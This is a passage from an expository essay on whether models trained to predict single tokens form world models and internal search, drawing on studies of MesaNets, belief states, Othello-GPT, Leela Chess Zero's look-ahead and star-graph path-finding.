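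The paper notes that a MesaNet learns the objectives of its inner optimisation during training, but the programmers wrote the optimiser. They also fixed the general form of the objective, a squared error, so they know exactly where to find it. But training determines what the keys and values represent, so the programmers may not know what a given head is fitting.

### What these models optimise

All the fitting in this section is in-context, the mildest of the three senses of inner optimisation. The only criterion for the estimate of $W$ is how well it fits the prompt, and the estimate doesn't outlast the prompt. Even when a model fits $W$ well, no part of the calculation ranks states of the outside world, just as none does in a program that fits a line to data points.

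The papers call their trained models mesa-optimisers, but a single gradient step from zero hardly qualifies under the search definition, because the layer applies a fixed formula and never compares two candidate weights. Several layers that each improve the previous layer's estimate come closer, and the solver in a MesaNet, which uses its remaining error to determine when to stop, comes closer still. Even these refine one estimate by following a gradient, which is very different from choosing among plans.

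Narrow outputs don't explain why the fitting develops either. In the sequence experiments, the model outputs a vector as large as the ones it reads, and the loss scores every number in it. The fitting develops because the sequences vary, and each follows a rule that the model could not have stored in advance. The switch from memorising to counting as $K$ grows resembles the 2019 toy model, in which work moves from training to run time as the number of situations increases.

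Such a model can still fail badly on unfamiliar data, as the layer with the wrong step size does, but its error comes from fitting the prompt poorly, and a better fit would remove it. A model with an outside aim might fit the prompt perfectly and still give a different answer.

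## World models learned from one-symbol answers

Suppose a machine is always in one of 1,024 states, numbered 0 to 1,023. A model sees some readings from the machine and then answers a yes-or-no question about its state. If the question is always whether the number is above 511, the model can answer perfectly without distinguishing state 3 from state 400, because the answer only separates the states into two groups of 512. But the question could instead be about one digit of the number written in ten-digit binary, such as whether the third digit is a 1. The answers to ten such questions, one for each digit, identify the state, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

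Each answer is still one bit, but a model that may be asked any of the ten questions needs all ten digits. So although training scores only the answers, as Ruthenis points out, it can produce a detailed world model from narrow answers if together they depend on enough of the world.

The timing of the question also affects how much the model must store. A model that receives the question first can look for one digit in the readings and ignore the rest, but if the question comes after the readings are gone, the model must already have stored all ten digits.

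### When the question arrives later

John Wentworth turned this idea into a theorem by revising an older one. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator (a device that controls a system, as a thermostat controls a room) that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of its system. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth objects that their proof shows only that the best simple regulator behaves as if it worked out the system's state and then acted on it. The regulator may not represent that state anywhere. The proof also assumes that the regulator receives the state directly, so a device that merely copies its input to its output could count as a model.

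In Wentworth's version, the regulator first receives data $X$ about a hidden state $S$ and keeps only a summary, $M$. A second input then arrives and determines the task, and the regulator has to respond using the summary and this second input. He assumes that its responses are the best possible and that the summary holds no more information than they require. He also assumes that the tasks are varied enough. If two sets of data imply different probabilities for the hidden state, at least one task must have a different best response for each. It follows that

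$$M(x) = M(x') \iff P(S\mid X=x) = P(S\mid X=x')$$

so the summary is a belief state, possibly in some other encoding.

The proof has two cases. If two sets of data imply the same probabilities, every task has the same best response for both, so a summary that distinguishes them contains unnecessary information. If they imply different probabilities, some task requires different responses, but a summary that merges them would lead to the same response for both, which would be wrong for at least one.

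The condition on tasks is stricter than it looks. Suppose the third digit is 60 per cent likely to be a 1 given one set of readings and 90 per cent likely given another. The best yes-or-no guess is "yes" both times, so the summary can merge the two cases. A model that must give a probability, as a language model does, has to distinguish them. Even then, only a question about both digits can distinguish two digits that are independently 50–50 from two that are 50–50 but always equal.

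The narrow channel in this theorem is the summary, which lies between the data and the task. The theorem doesn't depend on the size of the response. Wentworth compares the result to the way an information bottleneck can force a system to use an inner optimiser, but his proof covers only what the regulator stores and includes nothing about search.

Transformers don't meet his conditions exactly. Their attention heads can read from earlier positions, ordinary training doesn't penalise them for storing too much, and their predictions are not perfect. Good performance also doesn't always require a model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on artificial life has produced many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. The theorem makes it reasonable to look for belief states in a trained transformer, but it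 doesn't guarantee that they are there.

### Belief states in small transformers

In a sequence, later symbols supply the later questions. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. It has three hidden states, according to which of the three comes next. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle started can work out the probability of each state from the symbols so far:

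| Symbols seen | Probability that the source is about to print the fixed 0, the fixed 1, the random bit | Next symbol is 0 | Symbol after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three rows give the same prediction for the next symbol, so a predictor scored only on that symbol could treat them alike. But if the next symbol is 0, the one after it is certain to be 1 in the second row and 0 in the third. A predictor that didn't distinguish those two rows would then do badly.

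The general rule for updating a belief state is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\eta$ lists the current probabilities of the hidden states, $x$ is the new symbol, and each entry of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the source prints $x$ while moving from one given state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits three symbols. Any belief about its current state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that can arise from Mess3 form a fractal, an intricate pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, so the transformer's activations would be unlikely to match it by chance. The researchers recorded the final 64-number residual vector for every possible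 input, then fitted a single linear regression from these vectors to the correct belief states.

The regression reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. It worked nearly as well when fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs and tested on the rest. Shuffling the belief states among the inputs made the regression map every vector to the middle of the triangle, so regression would not find the pattern in just any set of vectors. The fit also improved gradually during training.

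Mess3 is a weak test of whether a model keeps more information than it needs to predict the next symbol, because beliefs that are far apart usually give different predictions. A second source prints two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the true belief states accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations of them, while distances between the next-symbol predictions accounted for only 31 per cent.

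They could recover this second set of belief states only from all the layers together, not from any single layer. The final layer feeds only the next prediction, so it can drop a distinction that matters only for later predictions. Attention at later positions reads from the earlier layers, where the distinction can remain.

The regression is only a probe, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network uses these representations to update beliefs. A hand-built transformer predicts the second source perfectly without representing its belief states linearly, so perfect prediction doesn't require a linear representation. The sources also had only three to five hidden states. For a board game or a language, the full list of probabilities would be longer than the residual vector, so a network could keep only a compressed version.

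### A board learned from a list of moves

Othello is a board game with far more states, and researchers have gone beyond probes to test whether a network uses its representation of the board. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight grid. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows directly which squares are occupied, but working out the colours requires applying the rules.

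Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such lists. A program had chosen the moves at random from the legal ones. The model never saw a board or a rule, and each answer was one of 60 squares. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent for an untrained network. Another version, trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, made illegal predictions 0.02 per cent of the time on games that did begin with that move, so memorised games can't explain the result.

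They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A small nonlinear network applied to the seventh layer's activations misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained Othello-GPT. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20 per cent. A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and two colleagues reported a linear representation. They found it by labelling discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc switches between these labels after every turn, so a probe for "black" has to combine the label with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do.

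To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probe classified one chosen disc as the other colour. They then compared the model's most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. This is good evidence that the predictions depend on the represented board, even in positions unlike any in training.

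The intervention results don't show how the model works out the board. A group led by a researcher who posts as jylin04 concluded in 2024 that Othello-GPT's calculations amount to "bags of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites the same work as showing that the model's picture of the game is fragmented. One such heuristic might change the colour of one square whenever a certain pair of moves appears in the list. A few hundred of these rules could track most boards correctly without any general procedure for flipping trapped discs. This is compatible with the intervention results, because the part of the model that chooses legal moves can use a board produced by such rules.

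### How useless features get trained

At any given turn, many discs have no effect on which moves are legal. If the loss at each position only rewards a good prediction of the next move, it isn't obvious why training would make the model represent those discs at all. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain it by dividing up the gradient. They choose one position and one layer, and ask how the training signal can affect what the residual stream contains there. For every weight in the network,

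$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part comes from the prediction made at the chosen position. The pre-cached part comes from predictions at later positions, where attention heads can read what the chosen position stored. The shared part, which doesn't pass through the chosen vector, exists because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that training builds for one position tends to appear at others.

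To separate the parts, the researchers calculate the gradient again with the chosen vector held constant. The shared part is what remains. Any part that disappears is direct if it came from the loss at that position, and pre-cached if it came from the loss at a later one.

The researchers first tried this on a toy task in which the first ten symbols are random and the next ten depend on which symbol most often followed an A in the first half. During the first half, knowing whether the previous symbol was an A doesn't help predict the next one, because it is random. When the researchers blocked the pre-cached part of the gradient, the model could not learn the task. When they also removed sharing by giving the two halves separate weights, probes had the most trouble finding this feature in the first half.

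For Othello, they called a disc useful at a given turn if flipping it would change the set of legal moves. They trained a six-layer model, then repeated the training run exactly and measured how far each part of the gradient pushed the board features towards their final form. These are the 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Part of the gradient | Useful discs | Useless discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
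| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

As expected, the direct part has no clear effect on useless discs. The other two parts still train the model to track them, though less strongly overall, and probes read useless discs less accurately than useful ones. Most of the training for useless discs seems to come from sharing, because the same weights have to track discs that matter in other positions. The measurements come from one training run and cover only 16 central squares, so the exact balance is uncertain.

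Pre-caching appears to matter a good deal in language. When Rofin and colleagues trained small models on children's stories, blocking the pre-cached gradient raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, so the model gave the true next token less than half as much probability on average. Simple grammatical features developed almost equally well without that gradient.

This partly answers the worry about narrow outputs. Each loss term concerns one symbol, but training updates the weights using the sum of all the terms, and a vector in the middle of the network receives gradients from every later position that reads it.

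### Good predictions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model whose one-symbol answers are always right is also right about which sequences are possible. The proof covers any source with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. It works because a continuation is legal only if each of its symbols is legal when it comes.

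But a model can be nearly always right without tracking the state of the world it predicts. The paper's example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and names a column at random gives a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, because columns are rarely full. To expose it, a tester has to follow the game for long enough to fill a column.

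The researchers therefore devised tests that use longer continuations. In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same state, and the model should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different states, and if a continuation is legal after only one of them, the model should accept it after that sequence and reject it after the other.

They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each set of directions listed the start and destination, then turns such as "north" and "east". One set of journeys followed the shortest routes, another followed the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and a third took random routes. They also tested Li and colleagues' two Othello models, one trained on random games and the other on about 110,000 championship games.

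| Training data | Top prediction is legal | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid sequences when random detours replace 10% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Manhattan, altered street lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Manhattan, random journeys | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 95% | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
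| Othello, random games | 100% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

A perfect world model would score 1 on both tests. Probes recovered the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time in all three Manhattan models, despite their poor compression scores. The researchers also tried to draw a map from the random-journey model's routes. Its streets ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the map stayed much closer to the real one, so occasional errors alone did not explain the model's distorted map.

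Models trained on random data did much better than those trained on expert routes or games. This may be because random sequences cover more situations, and so contain more of the questions that distinguish one state from another. A driver who always takes the shortest route never shows what happens after a wrong turn. The random data sets were also larger, but size can't be the whole explanation. The model trained on journeys with altered street lengths scored no better than the one trained on shortest routes, although it had 31 million journeys, more than ten times as many.

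The compression test may be too harsh on the championship model. It counts a move as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1 per cent, but an accurate predictor of expert play should give many legal but foolish moves a lower probability than that. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* treats the sensitivity of such thresholds as a weakness and proposes a method that avoids them. The model's failure on the detour test is harder to attribute to the test's design. When one move in ten was replaced by a random legal one, the model nearly always went on to produce an illegal move.

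### What a model carries over to a new task

A model might track states well enough to predict and still be unable to use them for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by giving trained models new tasks. For Othello, they assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to every board and trained the model further on a few examples. If the model relies on the board, it should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and across many such tasks it should often give different labels to different boards.

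Transformers did poorly, scoring 0.62 for telling boards apart, compared with 0.84 for an identical network that had never learned to predict moves. The trained models tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a model further to output the whole board. Even when it got discs wrong, the legal moves on its board often matched those on the real one.

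This is compatible with the random-game model's excellent scores in the earlier tests. Those tests checked only which sequences of moves the model accepts, while the later ones measured what it learns most easily from a handful of examples. A network can keep enough information to continue a game correctly while making the next set of legal moves far more prominent than the rest of the board. Rofin and colleagues' results suggest that this happens because only useful discs get the direct part of the gradient.

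The same paper reports a similar failure in physics. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict planets' positions, explaining over 99.99 per cent of the variation. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The formulas they found looked nothing like this, and differed for each sample of solar systems.

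The model may still have learned something about gravity. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass cancels out of its acceleration and has almost no effect on the orbit when the sun is far heavier. Training on positions therefore did little to encourage or enable the model to learn the planet's mass, one of the quantities the new task required.

### Getting from the state to the answer

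These experiments weaken one part of the argument from narrow outputs. A world model can form even when each answer is a single symbol, and its quality depends much more on which situations the training data cover than on how many bits each answer holds. The experiments provide much less evidence about Ruthenis's extraction step, in which the predictor has to find the relevant facts in its world model and turn them into an answer.

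In the simplest cases, that step is trivial. For the source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, the probability that the next symbol is 0 is the probability that the fixed 0 is next plus half the probability that the random bit is next. The same kind of weighted sum works for Mess3, so a network that already represents the belief state needs only one linear calculation to predict the next symbol. Finding the legal moves in Othello takes more work, but a fixed check of the eight directions from each empty square is enough. There are at most 480 such lines, and a network could check them in parallel without ranking any moves.

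The shortest taxi routes and the championship games are different, because a program or a player had already compared options to produce them. The Manhattan model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new journeys, despite its poor map. It might have compared several routes or followed learned habits about which way to turn for a given destination. Vafa and colleagues tested the routes it produced and whether it represented its current location, but neither result shows which it did.

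## Chess and path-finding: when predicting moves yields search

A model that predicts expert moves is predicting the result of someone else's search, but it may not do any searching of its own. Researchers have looked for search inside networks on two tasks where the answer is a single move. In chess, they found a network that represents moves several turns ahead and uses them to choose its current move. On a far simpler path-finding puzzle, networks trained to predict the next token only guessed until researchers changed the training.

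### A network that predicts the result of a search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search, a hand-written program that explores possible continuations. The network has a policy output, which gives every legal move a probability, and a value output, which estimates the result of the game. The search visits moves more often if they have a high probability or lead to promising positions, and the engine plays the move with the most visits.

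Those visits also provide the training target for the policy. If the search makes $n$ visits from a position and $n_m$ of them go to move $m$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\log p(m)$$

where $p(m)$ is the policy's probability for that move. This is the prediction loss, except that the right answer is a set of shares instead of a single token, and the policy does best by matching those shares. The policy therefore learns to predict, in one pass through the network, what a much longer calculation will conclude.

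The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. It treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token, and its attention heads can read from any square. It plays far better than most amateurs even without the tree search.

### Look-ahead in a single pass

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the tree search and studied the policy alone. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. They count each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

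To find positions that simple rules can't solve, they discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 per cent. Leela also had to give each of those moves at least 50 per cent. The small network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, because otherwise the third move would be uncertain. This left 22,500 puzzles. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4.

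For activation patching, they altered each board slightly, for example by removing a pawn. They chose alterations that made Leela abandon its original move but hardly affected the small network. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered board. At layer 10, patching the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any square other than this one, the altered square and the first move's destination averaged 0.55, enough to take 50 per cent to 37.

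One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the single attention value that controls this transfer to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 attention values together. Other heads have attention patterns that resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles with longer lines. The network thus seems to use these heads to work out what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

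Finally, a probe given the first move's destination square predicted the third move's destination square with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network.

Together these tests are strong evidence of look-ahead, at least in the positions that Jenner and colleagues selected. In 83 per cent of those positions, the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, usually to take a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. The tests also covered only the best line, so they could not show whether the network compares it with other lines.

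### Comparing two lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, since probes predicted it only slightly better than they did on an untrained network.

He also examined 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, where the network gave each line's first move a probability of about one half. Overwriting the square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. This comes close to demonstrating search, because the experimenter can change which of two candidates ranks higher.

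The comparison might happen only at the output. Since the probabilities must add up to one, anything that lowers the probability of one first move raises the other's, even if the network scored the two lines separately. But the network would still be selecting between candidates by scores that depend on later moves, which arguably meets the definition of search, though on a very small scale.

It is unclear what role the opponent's replies play in this search. A program that searches a game tree has to consider them, yet Cruz found no set of puzzles in which a reply had a significant direct effect when it landed on a different square from the other moves. Probes could still find information about such replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

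### Right answers that the network discards

Even if the network finds a good move by look-ahead, it may output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used the logit lens to read a move from each layer of the same network. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. They call these "forgotten puzzles", and nearly half of them end in checkmate.

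Look-ahead still seemed to work in these positions. Patching produced the same pattern as before, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for puzzles the network solved. But 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. The last layers give more weight to the safety of the player's own king and less to attack.

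The researchers then shifted the activations in a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this shift, it solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, which supports their explanation. But it also solved about a third of the puzzles that it had not solved at any layer, so the shift may have made it favour riskier moves in general, which helps because many puzzles reward a sacrifice.

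The training target does not explain the mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93 per cent of its visits on the winning move, so the loss would have rewarded that move. The network's look-ahead also pointed to it, but the output departed from the target because of a general tendency towards caution. Such positions probably never came up in training, where caution usually agreed with the search.

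### Search or very good heuristics?

The network may instead have learned a very large number of heuristics. For example, it could recognise a fork, in which one piece attacks two others, without representing any later move. Such heuristics can't explain why the first move depends so heavily on the third move's destination square. But the network could also have learned longer patterns, such as a sacrifice on one square followed by mate on another.

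Some of Cruz's results look like such a collection. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player just moved to and the player then moves somewhere else, and it matters more if the line ends in checkmate. Different heads matter for other patterns. But the layer 12 head seems to respond to the same pattern whether it begins at the first move or the third, so at least part of the mechanism is reusable. Cruz concludes that he cannot tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

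A network could also combine search with heuristics. With about 30 legal moves per turn, there are some 27,000 possible sequences of three moves, and a network with 15 layers and 64 positions can't examine each one. It would need heuristics to pick out a few, just as the tree search uses the policy to choose where to begin. Hubinger and colleagues expected chess to favour search because most positions are new. The evidence so far suggests a short look-ahead along a few lines, combined with heuristics that can override it.

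### The star graph

Chess is too complicated for researchers to say exactly what a network must compute. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a puzzle in which they can. A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, and theirs is a star with $d$ arms of equal length that meet at a centre. The model has to give the path from the centre to the end of one arm. Take a star with three arms:

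- 7 → 12 → 40 → 3
- 7 → 25 → 8 → 61
- 7 → 33 → 19 → 54

The model reads the nine links in random order, followed by the start (7) and the goal (61). The right path is 7, 25, 8, 61. Every puzzle has new numbers in new places, so the model can't memorise a path.

During training, the model predicts each node from the correct earlier nodes. After "7, 25", it only has to find the link that starts at 25, which leads to 8, and it can find each later node the same way. These lookups don't use the goal, and transformers learn them easily.

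The rule doesn't determine the first step, because three links start at 7. The model could choose between them by tracing the path backwards. The link into 61 comes from 8, and the link into 8 comes from 25, so the first step is 25. Once the model has learned to look up the other nodes, their loss is close to zero, and predicting them no longer trains it to trace the path backwards. Only the first step still has a loss to reduce. A model that gives each arm a probability of one third has a loss of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ on that step.

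Learning to trace backwards from this one signal is hard because a partial solution doesn't improve the model's predictions. A model that takes one correct step back from 61 and then goes wrong still picks an arm at random. Bachmann and Nagarajan estimate that if each of $l$ steps could be any of $C$ operations, training might have to find the one right combination among $C^l$. With ten operations and five steps, that is 100,000 combinations, all but one of which leave the model guessing. Hubinger and colleagues call this obstacle reachability. The algorithm is simple, but no sequence of small improvements leads to it.

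The experiments came out as this account predicts. The researchers trained several networks on 200,000 puzzles of a single shape, then tested them on new puzzles of the same shape. These are the results for the 36-layer GPT-2 Large, which they trained further on the puzzles:

| Star | Guessing | Ordinary next-token training | Training on the first step alone | All nodes predicted at once | Path in reverse order |
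|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes per path | 50% | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With ordinary training, the model found the right path about once in $d$ attempts. When the researchers started it on a randomly chosen arm, it followed that arm to the end more than 99 per cent of the time in stars with up to ten arms, whether or not the arm led to the goal. Mamba, which has a different architecture, also failed, so the problem isn't specific to transformers.

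### Predicting several nodes at once

The fifth column of the table shows what happened when Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the answer during training by replacing the correct earlier nodes with copies of a meaningless token. The model then had to predict the whole path from the list of links. The lookup rule no longer worked, because the model couldn't see the previous node.

This restored a gradual route to the solution. In the example, the model can find 8 in one step by looking for the link that leads to 61, and that alone lowers the loss. It can then use 8 to find 25. During training, accuracy rose first for the nodes nearest the goal, which supports this explanation. Reversing the answer worked even better because the model can then find each node from the previous one with a single lookup.

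However, predicting several nodes at once did not reliably solve the problem. It failed with 20 arms and with long arms, and networks that had not first been trained on text could solve only the smallest star, if any. A model that traces the path backwards does look ahead, since it has to work out a later node before an earlier one, but it isn't searching over candidates because it follows a chain of lookups without comparing arms.

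Later papers disagree about how to describe the failure. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, attributes it to too much supervision, because the shortcut absorbs the signal from the later nodes. Excess supervision can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 Large also stayed at chance when trained on the first step alone. Frydenlund adds that the puzzle's small size makes it hard, because the model can't break its single choice into easier parts. He also shows that changes to the training let ordinary language-model architectures solve it. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise concludes that the failure comes from optimisation under the next-token objective, since a transformer can learn the solution under a modified objective.

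Changing the data can also help. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adds a later node to the training examples as a subgoal and reports success on longer problems. The length of the arms matters too. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) studies a star with only one node between the centre and the goal, and describes choosing that node as "demanding genuine planning". That description seems too strong, because a single lookup from the goal gives the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan had already listed such short paths among the cases that next-token training could learn.

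### Graphs that teach a transformer to search

A model that only predicts one step can learn to look ahead if its training examples are suitable. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a graph, a start and a goal, and trained them to name the next node on a path between the two. Links in these graphs run in one direction and never form a loop. A puzzle's difficulty depends on its lookahead, roughly the number of steps the model must explore before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

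The researchers compared three sources of training graphs, using 883 million examples from each. The first drew links at random. Most of its puzzles had a lookahead of one or two, and a model trained on them had low accuracy even at a lookahead of five. The second consisted of star-shaped graphs whose arms varied in number and length, and its model did reasonably well on some other graphs but worse on the random ones. For the third, they spread the lookaheads evenly and removed patterns that would let simple rules succeed. A six-layer model trained on these graphs was almost perfect on all three kinds.

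Saparov and colleagues' model succeeded with stars, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan's failed when it trained on the first step alone. Differences between the experiments may explain the opposite results. Bachmann and Nagarajan used 200,000 examples and gave every arm the same length. A mixture of lengths includes short arms, which need only one or two lookups, so partial solutions can lower the loss. Saparov and colleagues also let every token attend to every other, whereas tokens in a language model can attend only to earlier ones. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

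To find out how the balanced model worked, the researchers traced which attention operations affected its answer and what information each one used. Each node's activations store a list of other nodes it can reach. If node 1's list extends to node 3, and node 3's list extends to node 5, an attention head can copy node 3's list into node 1's, which then extends to node 5. The distance can double with each merge, so four merges can cover up to 16 steps. This procedure accounted for nearly all the examples they examined, and they did not find it in an untrained network.

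This is better evidence of search than the star graph. The network builds lists for all the nodes in parallel and can then pick a neighbour of the start whose list contains the goal. It therefore has several candidates and a test for choosing between them, although the test is only whether a branch reaches the goal given in the prompt.

A model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing longer. As the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, until almost none did. Wider models found a poor solution sooner but did not reliably reach a good one with less training. Letting a model write out intermediate steps reduced the number of layers it needed, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. These networks were very small, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones, or training that starts with easy puzzles, might do better.

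Training on puzzles that are too hard can lead a network to learn a heuristic instead of an exact algorithm. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied whether a simplified transformer can tell if two nodes are connected. They prove that $L$ layers are enough when no two connected nodes are more than $3^L$ links apart, or 27 links for three layers. Training graphs within this limit push the network towards an exact algorithm, while those beyond it favour a heuristic based on how many links each node has. When the researchers removed the graphs that exceeded the limit, standard transformers learned the exact algorithm too.

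A correct answer about whether a path exists is also poor evidence that the network traced one. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalisation on graphs made of separate chains. It suggests this is because a network can give the nodes of a grid simple coordinates and use them to judge whether a path exists.

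### Why the results differ

Leela's training gives partial credit for simple skills, unlike training on the star graph. A policy that has learned only to capture undefended pieces already predicts many of the tree search's choices. Recognising a checkmate one move away lowers the loss a little more, and so does looking two moves further. On a star graph with long arms, a model gets no credit for the first step until it can trace the whole arm.

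Chess also has no equivalent of following an arm. Leela trains on individual positions, each with its own target, and even in a written record of a game, the previous moves rarely determine the next one. Ordinary text falls between chess and path-finding. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels would learn to write a resolution from the backstory already on the page, without learning to plan the backstory in advance. They did not test this, and whether language models plan is a separate question with its own evidence.

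Each additional layer can extend a search further in a graph than in chess. On a graph, a transformer has a token position for every node, and merging lists can double the distance they cover at each layer. In chess, each further move multiplies the number of possible board positions by about 30, and the network has only 64 squares on which to represent them. Leela therefore cannot search exhaustively, as a transformer can on a small graph, which may be why its look-ahead is so selective.

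Variety in the training examples favours search only if simpler rules fail on enough of them. Random graphs vary widely, but most need so little lookahead that the model never learned to handle the harder ones. In the terms of the 2019 toy model, random graphs contain far fewer distinct situations than they seem to. A similar shortage may explain the puzzles whose solutions Leela found and then dropped. Its lookahead found the winning sacrifices, but training had probably included too few similar positions for the last layers to learn when to prefer a sacrifice to a safer move.

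The star graph also tests, on a small scale, the argument from narrow outputs. GPT-2 Large guessed when it had to output only one node. When it had to produce the whole path without help, it learned to look ahead on three of the five stars. The wider answer helped because there was more output to score during training. But training on the balanced graphs produced search even with a one-node answer, so a narrow output doesn't prevent search. In these experiments, search depended on whether training could reward its early stages and whether an easier rule would work instead.

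## Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line

Writing the second line of a rhyming couplet is a problem like the first step in the star graph, because the early words have to lead to a suitable ending. But a language model could also follow an easier rule, which is to write whatever follows from the first line and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku had possible last words ready before it began the line, although they had expected it to follow the easier rule.

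### Finding and changing the last word

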